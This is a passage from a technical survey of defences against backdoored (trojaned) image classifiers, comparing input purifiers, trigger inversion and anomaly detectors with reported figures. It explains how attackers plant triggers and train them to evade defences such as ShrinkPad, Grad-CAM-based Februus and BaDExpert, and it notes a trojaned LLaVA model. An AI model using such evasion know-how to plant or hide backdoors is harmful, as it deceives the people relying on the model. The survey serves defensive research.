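All these defences depend on the network having learned a fragile trigger, and an attacker who trains the network can prevent that. In the paper that introduced ShrinkPad, Li and colleagues repeated their attacks but randomly flipped, shrank and padded the triggered pictures during training. The patch trojan then succeeded 100% of the time against both Flip and ShrinkPad, and the faint-square trojan succeeded at least 98.7% of the time.

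In a shorter 2021 version of the work, Li and colleagues point out that an attacker could easily train against a known transformation, and can train against a range of common ones if they have to guess which the defender will use.

Many attackers would want a robust trigger anyway. A sticker on a real sign appears at different sizes and angles as the camera moves, so a trigger that works only in one corner at one size is of little use on a road. Li and colleagues printed some triggered CIFAR-10 pictures and photographed them from near and far. In all the pictures they show, the ordinary trojan failed and the one trained with random transformations succeeded. The demonstration was small, but it means that simple transformations are weakest against the triggers that matter most in the physical world. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, a 2026 paper on triggers other than the one the attacker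 planted, assumes that any trigger meant for realistic use tolerates some compression and resizing.

The defender can respond with a stronger change. When Li and colleagues trained a trojan to withstand shrinking by up to four pixels, its success dropped sharply once the defender shrank pictures by more than four. But *REFINE* (2025) reports that heavier padding, which makes triggers less effective, also lowers accuracy. The attacker can also train the trojan to withstand more shrinking. Patch trojans trained for shrinking beyond four pixels still succeeded about 100% of the time against four-pixel ShrinkPad.

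Qiu and colleagues suggest keeping several sets of transformations and picking one at random for each input, so that the attacker can't predict the exact result. They didn't test this against an attacker who trains for it. Training on random placements was enough to defeat ShrinkPad, which already places each picture at random.

After strong blurring stopped the faint grid in the 2026 work, Yang and colleagues switched to a coarser grid that alternates every two pixels. A Gaussian filter with σ = 1 leaves about 20% of the coarser grid's contrast, compared with 1% for the finer one. Against the two stronger filters, the coarser trigger succeeded 51% to 71% of the time on CIFAR-10, and at least 98% of the time when they doubled its strength at test time. They had also poisoned 100 training pictures instead of 20, so the improvement can't be attributed to the coarser grid alone. The extra poisoning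 makes the attack harder for someone who slips pictures into another person's dataset, but not for someone who trains the whole network and gives it away.

Even knowing the trigger's pattern did not fully protect the defender. Yang and colleagues tried a defence that estimates how much of the original fine grid is in each picture and subtracts it. Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 pictures stayed at 94.72%, but the attack still succeeded 50.04% of the time, and 89.19% of the time when the trigger was twice as strong.

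Autoencoders struggle to remove triggers that resemble ordinary picture content, and such triggers can also resist these simpler changes. *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization* (2025) describes a trojan that responds to a prominent feature of the picture, such as its colours. The attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 stayed at nearly 100% under JPEG compression at 75% quality, under a three-pixel blur, and under random shifts and rotations. All of these changes weakened BadNets patches.

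## Rebuilding the input with a second model

Blurring or shrinking a picture damages the object along with the trigger. A generative model, a network trained to produce realistic pictures, can repair some of that damage, so the defender can alter the input more heavily and still give the classifier a usable picture. The 2017 autoencoder handled both removal and repair in a single pass. Most later purifiers first delete or corrupt part of the picture, then reconstruct that part based on what such pictures usually contain.

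### Cutting out what drives the prediction

To change a model's prediction, a patch trigger such as a sticker on a stop sign must outweigh everything else in the image. *Februus* (Doan, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2019) therefore locates the region that most influences the prediction, removes it and fills in the gap.

It finds the region with Grad-CAM, a method for explaining image classifiers. The last convolutional layer of a classifier outputs a stack of feature maps, coarse grids that record where particular visual features appear. Let aᵢ(u,v) be the value of map i at grid position (u,v), and let s be the network's score for the label it predicted. Grad-CAM first measures how strongly each map pushes that score up, by averaging the gradient of the score over all Z grid positions:

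wᵢ = (1/Z) Σ ∂s/∂aᵢ(u,v).

It then adds the maps together with these weights and sets negative totals to zero:

H(u,v) = max(0, Σᵢ wᵢ aᵢ(u,v)).

Suppose a trojaned network classifies a stop sign that has a yellow sticker on it as a speed-limit sign. One map responds to yellow squares and has weight 0.8, and another responds to red paint and has weight −0.3. At the sticker, the maps have values 5 and 1, so H = 0.8·5 − 0.3·1 = 3.7. Elsewhere on the sign they have values 0 and 5, which gives −1.5, and H is set to 0 because the sum is negative. The heat map is therefore bright over the sticker and dark over the rest of the sign.

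Februus rescales the heat map to run from 0 to 1 and replaces everything above a threshold with a plain box. Doan and colleagues set the threshold separately for each task, removing as much as they could while keeping the drop in accuracy on held-out labelled pictures below two points. The hole alone can lower accuracy by up to 10 points, so a generative adversarial network (GAN) fills it in. A GAN trains a generator, which produces the filling, against other networks called discriminators, which learn to tell filled-in pictures from real ones. They trained the GAN on unlabelled clean pictures with holes of random size in random places. Februus does not work with black-box access because Grad-CAM needs gradients, and computing them requires the weights.

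In tests on CIFAR-10, German and Belgian traffic signs, and faces, Februus cut attack success from 100% to 0.25% or less, while clean accuracy fell by 0.1 to 1.7 percentage points. Bigger patches were harder to repair. When a Post-it note covered a quarter of a German sign, the attack succeeded only 1.9% of the time, but accuracy dropped to 80.6% because the GAN had to fill in the covered area. A source-specific trojan, which worked on 50 of 170 people, still succeeded 15.2% of the time.

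Doan and colleagues also tested an adaptive attack by training networks on Belgian traffic signs with a penalty for any Grad-CAM heat on triggered pictures. A weak penalty did not hide the trigger from Grad-CAM. A strong penalty lowered both attack success and clean accuracy, and it reduced the network's average confidence to below 20%, which a buyer could notice.

Februus did worse when Sun and colleagues tested it with two newer variants of Grad-CAM. On faces, clean accuracy fell from 95.5% to between 63% and 66%, although the model still labelled about 89% of triggered faces correctly. A clean face has no sticker for the heat map to highlight, so Februus probably cut out the features that identified the person. On German signs, the attack still succeeded 14.6% of the time with one variant and 38.0% with the other.

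### Hiding patches and restoring them

In *Mask and Restore*, Sun and colleagues propose BDMAE, a defence that uses only the suspect model's predicted label and a public masked autoencoder. It doesn't need the suspect model's weights or any clean pictures from the task. The autoencoder is a network trained on ImageNet photographs to fill in hidden parts of a picture. It divides the picture into a 14-by-14 grid of tiles and can restore the content even with 75% of the tiles hidden.

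BDMAE repeatedly hides a random three quarters of the image's tiles, restores them with an autoencoder and gives each tile two scores. One score is high if the restored tile looks different from the original. A patch trigger is unrelated to its surroundings, so the autoencoder is unlikely to reproduce it. The other score is high if the predicted label tends to change when the tile is hidden.

Both scores are noisy at first. Triggers usually form connected shapes, so BDMAE next hides groups of neighbouring high-scoring tiles. If this changes the prediction, BDMAE raises the scores of the hidden tiles and lowers those of the other high-scoring tiles. If not, it does the reverse. After ten rounds, it restores the tiles whose scores remain above a set of thresholds and sends the result to the classifier.

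With BDMAE, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 with patch triggers fell only from 93.3% to 92.7%, and the network labelled 91.1% of the purified triggered pictures correctly. Clean accuracy fell much more on 100 classes of ImageNet, from 82.3% to 69.5%. Input-specific squiggle triggers succeeded 10% to 13% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 21% to 27% on German traffic signs. BDMAE works fairly well against them because it processes each picture separately and never transfers a suspected trigger from one picture to another.

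Sun and colleagues designed BDMAE for local triggers. It mostly fails against triggers that cover the picture. *REFINE* reports that, with BDMAE in use, attacks on CIFAR-10 succeed 84.8% of the time for a Blended overlay, 99.9% for WaNet and 100% for a trigger that rotates the picture, compared with 3.2% for a patch. Whichever tiles BDMAE hides, the visible tiles still carry such a trigger, and the autoencoder uses them to restore the hidden ones.

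### Adding noise and reconstructing

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from pictures. During training, the program mixes a picture x₀ with random noise z,

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · z,

where ᾱ_t falls from nearly 1 towards 0 as the step number t rises. The network learns to estimate z from x_t. To purify an input, the defender adds noise up to some chosen step and then has the model remove it a little at a time. With too few steps the trigger survives, and with too many the object disappears as well and the model invents a new one. A solid patch can withstand a lot of noise. When Sun and colleagues tested DiffPure, a diffusion purifier designed against much fainter disturbances, patch triggers on CIFAR-10 still succeeded about 16% of the time.

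*Black-box Backdoor Defense via Zero-shot Image Purification*, by Shi, Du and colleagues, introduces ZIP, which blurs the input picture and then uses a pre-trained diffusion model to generate a sharp one, guided by the blurred copy. The broad shapes come from the input and the fine detail from the diffusion model. ZIP needs only black-box access to the model it defends and no clean pictures from the task. However, any part of a trigger that survives the blur also guides the reconstruction. *BadToken* (2025) reports that ZIP only partly protected a trojaned LLaVA, a model that describes pictures in words, because patch triggers could reappear in the restored pictures.

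SampDetox, a later method, adds light noise everywhere to break faint triggers, then heavy noise where a comparison of image structure suggests a visible one. *SemPurify* (Yu, Meerza and colleagues, 2026) gives the diffusion model more information about the picture. A separate network first describes the suspect picture with tags, such as "church" and "tower", and a long list of numbers that captures finer detail. SemPurify then blurs the picture, and a text-to-image model restores it using the blurred copy, the tags and the numbers.

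Yu and colleagues compared these methods against five attacks: two kinds of patch, two overlays and WaNet. The table gives average clean accuracy, attack success and accuracy on triggered pictures, in per cent. Imagenette is a set of ten ImageNet classes.

| Defence | CIFAR-10 | German traffic signs | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.4 / 99.9 / 10.1 | 98.1 / 99.8 / 5.9 | 86.2 / 89.9 / 18.8 |
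| BDMAE | 88.3 / 40.3 / 45.9 | 97.3 / 26.2 / 65.7 | 80.7 / 35.7 / 44.8 |
| ZIP | 75.7 / 2.7 / 71.7 | 81.3 / 6.8 / 75.3 | 81.3 / 6.6 / 78.8 |
| SampDetox | 78.1 / 0.9 / 74.5 | 51.9 / 5.3 / 47.0 | 85.7 / 29.4 / 59.1 |
| SemPurify | 86.3 / 1.2 / 85.0 | 90.8 / 2.4 / 85.8 | 83.7 / 3.2 / 82.6 |

SemPurify did best overall, but its developers ran the comparison. They gave none of the methods clean pictures from the task, and this may have hurt SampDetox, which lost almost half its clean accuracy on traffic signs. On Imagenette, attacks using one overlay still succeeded 97.7% of the time against SampDetox, which its average result doesn't show.

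Results for the same purifier vary widely between tests. Against a BadNets patch on CIFAR-10, ZIP left attack success at 0.9% in the test by Yu and colleagues, 19.1% in *REFINE* and 81.1% in *BDFirewall* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025). Yu and colleagues used a two-by-two-pixel patch, which a blur removes more easily than the three-by-three patch used in the other two tests. Patch size can't explain the gap between 19.1% and 81.1%, which must come from other details of the patch, the network or ZIP's settings.

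Li, Zhu and colleagues argue that no single kind of reconstruction suits every trigger, so their defence applies three in a row. First, one network finds patches and another repaints them. Next, a third network estimates any overlay, and the defence subtracts it. Finally, a short diffusion process breaks faint triggers. The researchers trained the three networks on clean pictures with artificial patches and overlays added, so the defence requires clean pictures similar to the task's.

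The full sequence cut attack success rates to below 4.5% for all eleven attacks on CIFAR-10. Without the patch stage, a BadNets patch succeeded 93.0% of the time. Without the overlay stage, Blended succeeded 52.7% of the time and the SIG wave 98.9%, and without diffusion, WaNet succeeded 86.2% of the time. Running diffusion first raised the BadNets patch's success rate from 2.4% to at least 25%, because it smoothed the sharp edges that the first network uses to find patches.

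### Estimating the trigger from the network

None of the diffusion methods uses any information about the particular trojan. Trigger inversion tries to get that information from the suspect network. The best-known method, Neural Cleanse (Wang and colleagues, 2019), takes each label t in turn and searches for a mask m and pattern p that send clean pictures to t. It minimises

average of ℓ(f((1 − m)·x + m·p), t) + λ·‖m‖₁,

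where ℓ is large if the network's prediction is far from t, ‖m‖₁ is the total size of the mask, and λ sets how heavily size counts. Turning every picture into an ordinary label should require a large mask that covers much of the object. A trojan's target label needs only the trigger, so an abnormally small mask for one label is a sign of a trojan.

The defender can then add the estimated trigger to clean pictures, train a second network to recover the originals, and pass every input through that network. Alternatively, the defender can record which neurons the estimated trigger activates and flag inputs that activate them strongly. Both methods require clean pictures, and searching for the trigger efficiently also requires the model's weights.

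This search works well for patch triggers. A three-by-three patch on a CIFAR-10 picture covers only 9 of 1,024 pixels, so a mask that fits it is small and also gives a low loss. An overlay covers all 1,024 pixels, so the size penalty steers the search away from it. The search may then settle on a pseudo-trigger, a pattern that fools the network although no one planted it. *REFINE* warns that a purifier trained on a pseudo-trigger may damage clean features and leave the real trigger almost untouched.

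*Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (2024) used Neural Cleanse to repair trojaned networks' weights, and the results also show how well it estimated the triggers. Attack success fell from 95.0% to 1.3% for a BadNets patch but stayed at 99.9% for Blended and 98.3% for SIG. Clean accuracy for those two was unchanged to two decimal places, so the method apparently found no trojan and made no repair. But for LF, which also covers the whole picture, attack success fell from 99.3% to 1.4%. A trigger that covers the picture may therefore have a small substitute that works well enough for the repair.

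BTI-DBF (Xu and colleagues, 2024) looks for the internal features that the network uses to classify clean pictures, rather than for a small mask. It then trains a generator to alter pictures so that those features stay the same and all the others change as much as possible. In *REFINE*'s tests on CIFAR-10, input purification with BTI-DBF left attack success at 5.6% for a BadNets patch, 4.4% for WaNet and 61.5% for Blended. It recovered the patch well, but its estimate of the Blended overlay looked quite different from the real one. Even with the same patch, the attack still succeeded 88.9% of the time when the researchers planted it by another method, which leaves the labels of the poisoned pictures correct.

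### The trade-off and Theorem 1

*REFINE* (Chen, Shao and colleagues, ICLR 2025) starts from the observation that a purifier without a good estimate of the trigger has to alter everything. Against a BadNets patch on CIFAR-10, hiding more tiles with BDMAE lowered both attack success and clean accuracy, as did heavier padding with ShrinkPad. In plots of the network's internal features, clean pictures moved away from their original positions as the treatment grew stronger.

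SemPurify's results show a similar pattern. Against a cartoon overlay on Imagenette, restoration guided by tags alone held attack success to 0.3%, but clean accuracy was only 56.8%. Guidance from the detailed numbers alone gave 73.4% clean accuracy and 7.0% attack success. Giving the restorer more information from the suspect picture can also give it more of the trigger. Using both kinds of guidance gave the best clean accuracy, 79.4%, with attack success at 6.1%.

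Chen, Shao and colleagues offer a theorem to explain the trade-off. Let F be a network with K labels. It computes a list of K scores, f(x), and converts them to probabilities with the softmax function. Let x be a picture drawn at random from some collection, and let x̃ = T(x) be the same picture after pre-processing. Theorem 1 states that

E‖F(x) − F(x̃)‖₂ ≤ 2α√K · W₁(μ, μ̃).

The left side is the average distance between the network's output probabilities before and after pre-processing. On the right, μ is the distribution of the scores f(x) over the whole collection, and μ̃ is the distribution of f(x̃). W₁ is the Wasserstein-1 distance between them. If each distribution is a heap of sand, W₁ is the smallest average distance a grain must travel to turn one heap into the other. For example, if half the sand lies at 0 and half at 1, the average distance needed to move it all to 1 is 0.5.

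The factor α is the largest value of Φ(x̃|x)/Φ(x̃). The numerator is the probability density of getting x̃ from one picture x, and the denominator is the density of getting it from the whole collection. α is 1 if T's output does not depend on its input, and grows as that dependence gets stronger.

If the theorem were applied to triggered pictures, a pre-processor that barely changes the scores would also barely change the output, so the trojan would still work. The defence must therefore change the scores, but changing them for clean pictures reduces accuracy.

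However, the inequality is false as stated. Suppose T discards its input and returns another picture drawn at random from the same collection. The scores have the same distribution before and after, so W₁ and the right side are both 0. Yet the outputs differ whenever the new picture shows a different kind of object. The error comes from a step in the proof that picks the two labels whose probabilities change most for each pair of pictures, then treats them as the same two labels for every pair.

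A weaker statement does hold. For any label k,

|E F_k(x) − E F_k(x̃)| ≤ W₁(μ, μ̃),

where F_k is the probability that the network gives to label k, because softmax probabilities never change faster than the scores. If the target label has an average probability of 0.99 on triggered pictures, a defence that lowers it to 0.09 must move the scores by at least 0.9 on average. But nothing here forces a loss of clean accuracy. A perfect purifier would move the scores of triggered pictures a long way and leave those of clean pictures alone. The case for the trade-off therefore rests on experiments, and it applies to purifiers that can't tell the trigger from the rest of the picture.

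### Relabelling the outputs

*REFINE* drops the requirement that the pre-processor keep an image's content recognisable. The defender first reassigns the labels at random so that each of the network's outputs stands for a different class. In one of the paper's examples, the defender reads the network's "airplane" output as "cat". A trainable autoencoder in front of the network must then turn a photograph of a cat into an image that the network classifies as an airplane. The altered images contain nothing that a person could recognise, and the researchers hope that such a drastic change destroys any trigger.

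Training needs the network's weights, which stay fixed, and unlabelled clean pictures. The original network labels each picture, and the autoencoder learns to minimise

L = L_ce + λ·L_sup.

The first term, cross-entropy, is low when the shuffled output agrees with the original network's label. The second, a contrastive loss, is low when altered pictures of the same class resemble one another and differ from those of other classes. The number λ sets the balance between them.

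The researchers tested seven attacks, including patches, Blended, WaNet and rotation. On CIFAR-10, attack success was at most 1.7%, and clean accuracy fell by 0.8 to 3.0 points, to about 90% or 91%. On 50 classes of ImageNet, attack success was at most 2.7%. Clean accuracy rose slightly for three attacks and fell by 0.9 to 4.5 points for the other four.

Without the label shuffle, clean accuracy stayed high, but six of the seven attacks still succeeded 63% to 99.5% of the time. Chen, Shao and colleagues conclude that the shuffle frees the autoencoder to alter pictures more. The shuffle could also lower the measured attack success without removing the trigger. If a trigger survived, the network would output the target label and the shuffle would rename it, so the attack would count as a failure even though the user still got a wrong answer. Accuracy on triggered pictures would show whether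 this happened, but the results tables give only clean accuracy and attack success. For the BadNets patch, plots of the network's features show triggered and clean pictures mixed together after treatment, which suggests that the trigger was gone.

Chen, Shao and colleagues also tried an adaptive attacker who fine-tunes the trojaned network against a simulated copy of the defence. Against the real defence, the attack still succeeded only 1.0% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 1.1% on ImageNet. The attacker has to guess the shuffle, and ten labels can be shuffled in 1,334,961 ways that move every label. The fine-tuning also lowered the undefended network's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 91.7% to 84.5%. This was only one attack, and the researchers accept that a better one might succeed, since the method has no theoretical guarantee.

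### How much of the bought network is left

A strong enough second model can take over much of the network's work. *REFINE* raised a vision transformer's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 66–69% to 73–80%, so its autoencoder must have contributed knowledge that the transformer lacked. In principle, the autoencoder could recognise each object and draw a pattern that makes the network produce the right output. The network would then serve only as a lookup table from patterns to outputs.

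One of the paper's own experiments suggests a simpler defence for anyone with this much clean data, which is to train a new network to imitate the trojaned one and use the imitation instead. To adapt *REFINE* to black-box access, the researchers trained such an imitation on the trojaned network's outputs for unlabelled pictures. They meant it only as a stand-in for training the autoencoder. But for six of the seven attacks, the trigger worked on the imitation at most 4.3% of the time, with no other defence. The exception was WaNet, which still succeeded 99.8% of the time. The imitations had clean accuracies of 90% to 93%, compared with 87% to 90% for the original network defended by *REFINE*.

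SemPurify also raises the question of whether the user still needs the suspect classifier. If a trusted network can already tag a photograph "church", a user who only wants to recognise churches does not. Purification makes more sense when the second model recognises general image content and the suspect classifier does a specialised task, such as identifying 170 particular people.

### A trojan in the purifier

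A downloaded purifier may contain a trojan, just as a downloaded classifier may. Yu and colleagues assume that their tagging network is free of trojans, and Doan and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot interfere with the GAN's training. Neither assumption is safe for a file from a public repository. *Backdoor Sentinel* (2026) is about finding and removing trojans in diffusion models, the main component of ZIP, SampDetox and SemPurify.

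Yu and colleagues also tested a trojaned network that enlarges and sharpens pictures, a task similar to restoration. When its input carried the trigger, it produced the attacker's chosen image of a black bug. A trojaned purifier could likewise change a picture before it reaches a clean classifier, for example by turning a stop sign into a speed limit sign. The classifier would then label the picture it received correctly, and no test of the classifier alone would reveal the problem.

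Defenders can avoid this by training the purifier themselves, if they have enough clean images. With all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, *REFINE* reached 91.2% clean accuracy against a patch trojan. Clean accuracy was 83.9% with a fifth of the images and 78.0% with a tenth, the latter measured in a separate run.

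## Flagging inputs that look or register as abnormal

A defender can reject only abnormal inputs instead of rebuilding every input. An input may count as abnormal because its pixels are unlike those of clean inputs, because one region has undue influence on the prediction, or because the network processes it differently from other inputs that receive the same label.

An input can be abnormal in one of these ways and ordinary in the others. A grainy photograph of a stop sign at night has unusual pixels, but no small region decides its label, and a good network still processes it as a stop sign. A real pair of glasses used as a trigger has ordinary pixels but changes the label of whoever wears it. WaNet's smooth warp adds no odd texture and isn't confined to one region, so a defender has to look for its effect inside the network.

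### Unusual pixels

The one-against-the-rest classifiers of 2017 worked on raw pixel values. Zeng, Park and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers*, instead look at a picture's frequencies. They use the discrete cosine transform (DCT), also part of JPEG compression, which rewrites a picture as a sum of waves from broad to fine. For a row of N pixels with brightness g₀ to g_{N−1}, the strength of wave k is

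D_k = w_k Σ g_x cos[(π/N)(x + ½)k],

where w_k is a fixed scaling factor and a larger k means a finer wave. For a whole picture, the same calculation runs along both the rows and the columns.

Brightness changes gradually across most of a photograph, so the waves that make up the image get weaker as they get finer. A high-frequency artefact is an excess of fine waves. In a row of four pixels with brightness 10, 12, 14 and 16, the finest wave has a strength of about 0.4, leaving out the scaling factor. If a trigger turns the last pixel white (255), that strength rises to about 92.

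Patches produce artefacts because they have sharp edges. Overlays produce them because they mix two unrelated pictures, which makes neighbouring pixels less alike.

The defender has no triggers to learn from, so Zeng and colleagues made rough imitations. They altered clean pictures by adding a white block, a coloured block, random noise, a shadow or a faint copy of another picture, then trained a network to distinguish the discrete cosine transforms (DCTs) of clean and altered pictures. The detector does not use the suspect network, so it works with black-box access. However, it needs many clean pictures, and for CIFAR-10 the researchers used all 50,000 training images.

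The detector caught an average of 98.5% of triggered pictures across CIFAR-10, German traffic signs and faces. On CIFAR-10 it caught 90.5% of BadNets patches, compared with 1.4% for a detector trained on raw pixels. Half of the test pictures were clean, so the published accuracies imply false-positive rates of about 2% on CIFAR-10 and 12% on traffic signs. None of the test triggers appeared in training, but the imitation triggers used in training included random white blocks, which closely resemble BadNets squares, and faint second pictures, which closely resemble Blended overlays. The 98.5% is therefore a fair estimate only for triggers that resemble the imitations.

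When Zeng and colleagues ran the CIFAR-10 detector on traffic signs, it still caught at least 96% of each kind of trigger, but it also flagged about 63% of the clean signs. Further training on 100 clean signs and 100 altered copies cut the false-positive rate to about 17%, but it also cut the detection rate for the Blended trigger from 96.2% to 45.7%.

A smooth trigger, a broad pattern with no fine waves, avoids the artefacts. Blurring existing patterns gave Zeng and colleagues an average attack success rate of only 75.5%, but a smooth pattern found by optimisation succeeded 97.3% of the time. When they trained the detector on one blurred pattern, it learned to recognise that pattern but no others. Training on the optimised pattern, which a defender would first have to think of making, raised the average detection rate for other blurred triggers to 89.4%, although the optimised trigger still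 succeeded 19.7% of the time.

Xie, Qi and colleagues (*BaDExpert*, 2023) later tested the frequency detector against twelve attacks on CIFAR-10. It lowered average attack success from 97.2% to 13.0%, but the two smoothest triggers often evaded it, with SIG, the faint wave, succeeding 43.5% of the time and WaNet 86.5%. The detector's average AUROC was 0.731, and only about 0.75 even for patches that it caught every time. The researchers measured AUROC on pictures with added noise, which the detector had learned to flag, so false alarms on noisy clean pictures probably explain much of the low score.

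### Regions with undue influence

Unlike the frequency detector, SentiNet and NEO use the suspect network's predictions. They look for a region of the picture that drives the prediction, then paste it onto clean pictures. If the region is a patch trigger, most of those pictures should get the target label. The word "STOP" may decide the label of the sign it came from, but pasting it onto a speed-limit sign shouldn't often make the network predict a stop sign.

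*SentiNet* (Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino, 2018) looks for the region containing the trigger with Grad-CAM, the heat-map method that Februus also uses. The heat map may cover ordinary content, such as the face behind a patch, as well as the trigger. SentiNet therefore cuts the picture into segments and records which other labels the network gives them. It makes a heat map for each of the most likely of those labels and subtracts it from the original heat map, which leaves the candidate region.

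SentiNet pastes the suspect region of a picture onto 100 clean pictures and counts how many the network then gives the suspect picture's label. A large harmless region can also change predictions by covering the object underneath, so SentiNet repeats the test with the region filled with random noise and records the network's average confidence. If the network stays confident with the noise but the original contents change most labels, the contents caused the changes. SentiNet fits a curve to these two measurements for clean pictures and flags inputs that fall well beyond it. The method needs the network's weights as well as the clean pictures.

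On a face-recognition network with a square trigger, SentiNet caught 99.2% of the successful attacks and flagged 0.3% of clean faces. It did worse on a stop-sign network whose trigger was a yellow flower, with a detection rate of 85.0% and a false-positive rate of 13.1%. Chou and colleagues attribute this to that network's coarser heat maps, which probably included parts of the sign along with the flower.

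Chou and colleagues also tried to design patches that would leave a fainter heat map, and found that the patches became less effective as the heat map faded. However, they ran this test on a network that the attacker had not trained. An attacker who supplies the network can also adjust its weights, although this had a drawback for the attacker in the tests of Februus. Chou and colleagues could produce a false heat map by making small changes across the whole picture, but SentiNet assumes that the trigger is confined to one small area.

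NEO, the defence proposed in *Model Agnostic Defence against Backdoor Attacks in Machine Learning* (Udeshi, Peng and colleagues, 2019), needs only the network's predicted labels. It covers a small square of the image with the image's dominant colour, trying up to 400 random positions. Suppose the network classifies a digit as 7, but as 2 when the square covers the bottom right corner. NEO pastes the hidden pixels into the same corner of clean images of 2s. If the predicted label changes for enough of those images, NEO treats the pixels as a trigger and returns the label 2 to the user.

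To set NEO's threshold for confirming a trigger, the defender pastes random pieces of clean pictures onto other clean pictures and measures how often the label changes. The threshold must be well above this rate. Udeshi and colleagues used thresholds of 47.5% for faces, 80% for traffic signs and 90% for digits. Once NEO has confirmed a trigger, it checks only that position in later inputs, which saves time but could miss a trigger whose position varies.

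In tests that each used 450 clean pictures and 50 triggered ones, the pasting step reduced false alarms on faces and traffic signs. On faces, covering a square changed the label of 43 triggered pictures and 39 clean ones. Pasting cleared all 39 clean faces and confirmed all 43 triggers. Evidently, a small region can decide the label of one clean face without changing the labels of other pictures it is pasted onto. On traffic signs, pasting cut the false alarms from 15 to 8 but missed two more triggered pictures, leaving 38 of 50 detected. On handwritten digits, NEO found all 50 triggers and raised no false alarms.

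At first NEO missed source-specific triggers because it pasted the suspect pixels onto pictures from every class. Udeshi and colleagues fixed this by pasting them only onto pictures from the class the network predicts when those pixels are covered, which should be the trigger's source class. The new version detected all 100 triggered digits and 91 of 100 triggered CIFAR-10 pictures.

NEO did much worse in the TrojanZoo tests. Pang and colleagues fixed the false-positive rate at 5% and measured detection rates of 23% to 36% for seven attacks on CIFAR-10, and 64% for the attack that used a separate module. The triggers were only three pixels wide, and NEO detected larger ones more often.

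Neither method suits input-specific triggers, or one like WaNet's, which no small square can cover.

### Abnormal processing inside the network

An input's neighbours at a layer are the pictures that produce similar activations there. Topological Evolution Dynamics (TED), a 2024 method by Mo and colleagues, tracks how these neighbours change from layer to layer.

Suppose the defender has five clean, labelled pictures of each of ten objects, and the network classifies a photograph of a dog as a plane because it carries a trigger. The photograph's nearest neighbours among the clean pictures may still be dogs in the early layers, but they are planes in the last layer. A real photograph of a plane should have planes as its nearest neighbours in many more of the layers.

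TED turns this into a list of ranks. At layer ℓ, it sorts the clean pictures by distance from the input x and finds the first one that has the predicted label c:

R_ℓ(x) = min{k : the k-th nearest clean picture has label c}.

Over four layers, the triggered dog might have ranks of 20, 17, 6 and 1, and the real plane 3, 2, 1 and 1.

The ranks become unreliable when clean pictures are scarce, because the nearest picture may be very far away and still happen to have the predicted label. *TED++* (Le, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds a distance limit, described as a tube around each class's clean activations. It sets the tube's radius at each layer from the distances between nearby clean pictures. If the closest picture with the predicted label is farther away than this radius, the input gets the worst possible rank. In the example, if clean pictures lie within 3 units of one another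 and the nearest clean plane is 12 units from the input, TED gives a rank of 1 and TED++ gives 50.

TED++ then learns how the ranks of clean pictures normally vary together, using principal component analysis, which keeps only the main patterns of variation. It rebuilds the input's list of ranks, R(x), from those patterns to get R̂(x), and flags the input if

‖R(x) − R̂(x)‖²

is above a threshold. This resembles an autoencoder's reconstruction error, but it measures the input's path through the network instead of its pixels. Both methods need the weights, and TED++ needs at least two clean pictures per class.

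The table gives the average AUROC across nine attacks, which include patches, overlays, WaNet, input-specific triggers and source-specific ones.

| Clean pictures per class | CIFAR-10: TED | CIFAR-10: TED++ | German signs: TED | German signs: TED++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.870 | 0.992 | 0.952 | 0.980 |
| 10 | 0.836 | 0.985 | 0.937 | 0.966 |
| 5 | 0.830 | 0.967 | 0.907 | 0.958 |
| 2 | 0.692 | 0.946 | 0.650 | 0.878 |

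TED++ did worse than TED against some attacks. With five clean images per class on CIFAR-10, TED++ had an AUROC of 0.921 against Blended and 0.917 against WaNet, compared with 0.992 and 0.965 for TED. Its biggest gain was against a source-specific trigger, where the AUROC rose from 0.686 to 1.000. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, TED++ averaged 0.892 over four attacks.

BaDExpert instead tries to isolate the trojan in a second network, called the backdoor expert, B. To build B, Xie and colleagues copy the suspect network and briefly train the copy on clean pictures with deliberately wrong labels, for example labelling every cat a dog. B soon loses the ability to classify ordinary pictures but still responds to the trigger, presumably because nothing in the training pictures contradicts that response.

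They also train another copy, M′, on clean pictures with correct labels. This copy remains good at ordinary classification and loses some of the trojan. If the suspect network gives an input x the label ŷ, the detector computes

score(x) = M′'s confidence in ŷ / B's confidence in ŷ

and rejects the input if the score is low. Suppose the suspect network correctly labels a clean cat. M′ might be 95% confident in "cat" and B only 5%, for a score of 19. If a trigger makes the network call the cat a dog, M′ might be 20% confident in "dog" and B 95%, for a score of about 0.2.

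Xie and colleagues used 2,000 clean, labelled pictures for CIFAR-10. Across twelve attacks, the average AUROC was 0.990 and the lowest was 0.961. Average attack success fell from 97.2% to 5.1%, while clean accuracy fell by 0.9 points because the detector rejected some clean pictures. SIG and WaNet, which had often got past the frequency detector, succeeded at most 2.0% of the time. The most successful attack used input-specific triggers and succeeded 16.3% of the time. With 200 clean pictures instead of 2,000, the AUROC against Blended fell to about 0.90. On ImageNet, with about 6,000 clean pictures, the AUROC was at least 0.999 for all five trojaned networks tested.

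The method assumes that a network can forget ordinary classification without forgetting the trojan. An attacker can tie the two together by making the trigger's effect depend on the object in the picture. Xie and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.975 against a source-specific attack and 0.955 against an all-to-all attack. An attack designed against BaDExpert lowered the AUROC further, to 0.870, by using a modified trigger at test time, chosen to produce little response in B. This modification also weakened the attack, which worked only 73.5% of the time even without a defence.

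### Rare inputs and ordinary objects

The main objection to anomaly detection is that legitimate inputs can be abnormal too. A road camera will sometimes record a sign half covered in snow, and a door camera will sometimes record a face with a bandage. Even ordinary inputs can be flagged if they differ from the detector's training data. The frequency detector raised false alarms on 63% of clean traffic signs because it had been trained on other kinds of images.

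Other triggers look normal. Abbasi and colleagues describe trojans in face-recognition networks that respond to a pair of glasses, which would give a guard no reason to stop the wearer. They also describe studies that used sunglasses, T-shirts and Post-it notes as triggers. These objects worked well under many conditions, although their position, the camera angle and the image quality affected how well they worked.

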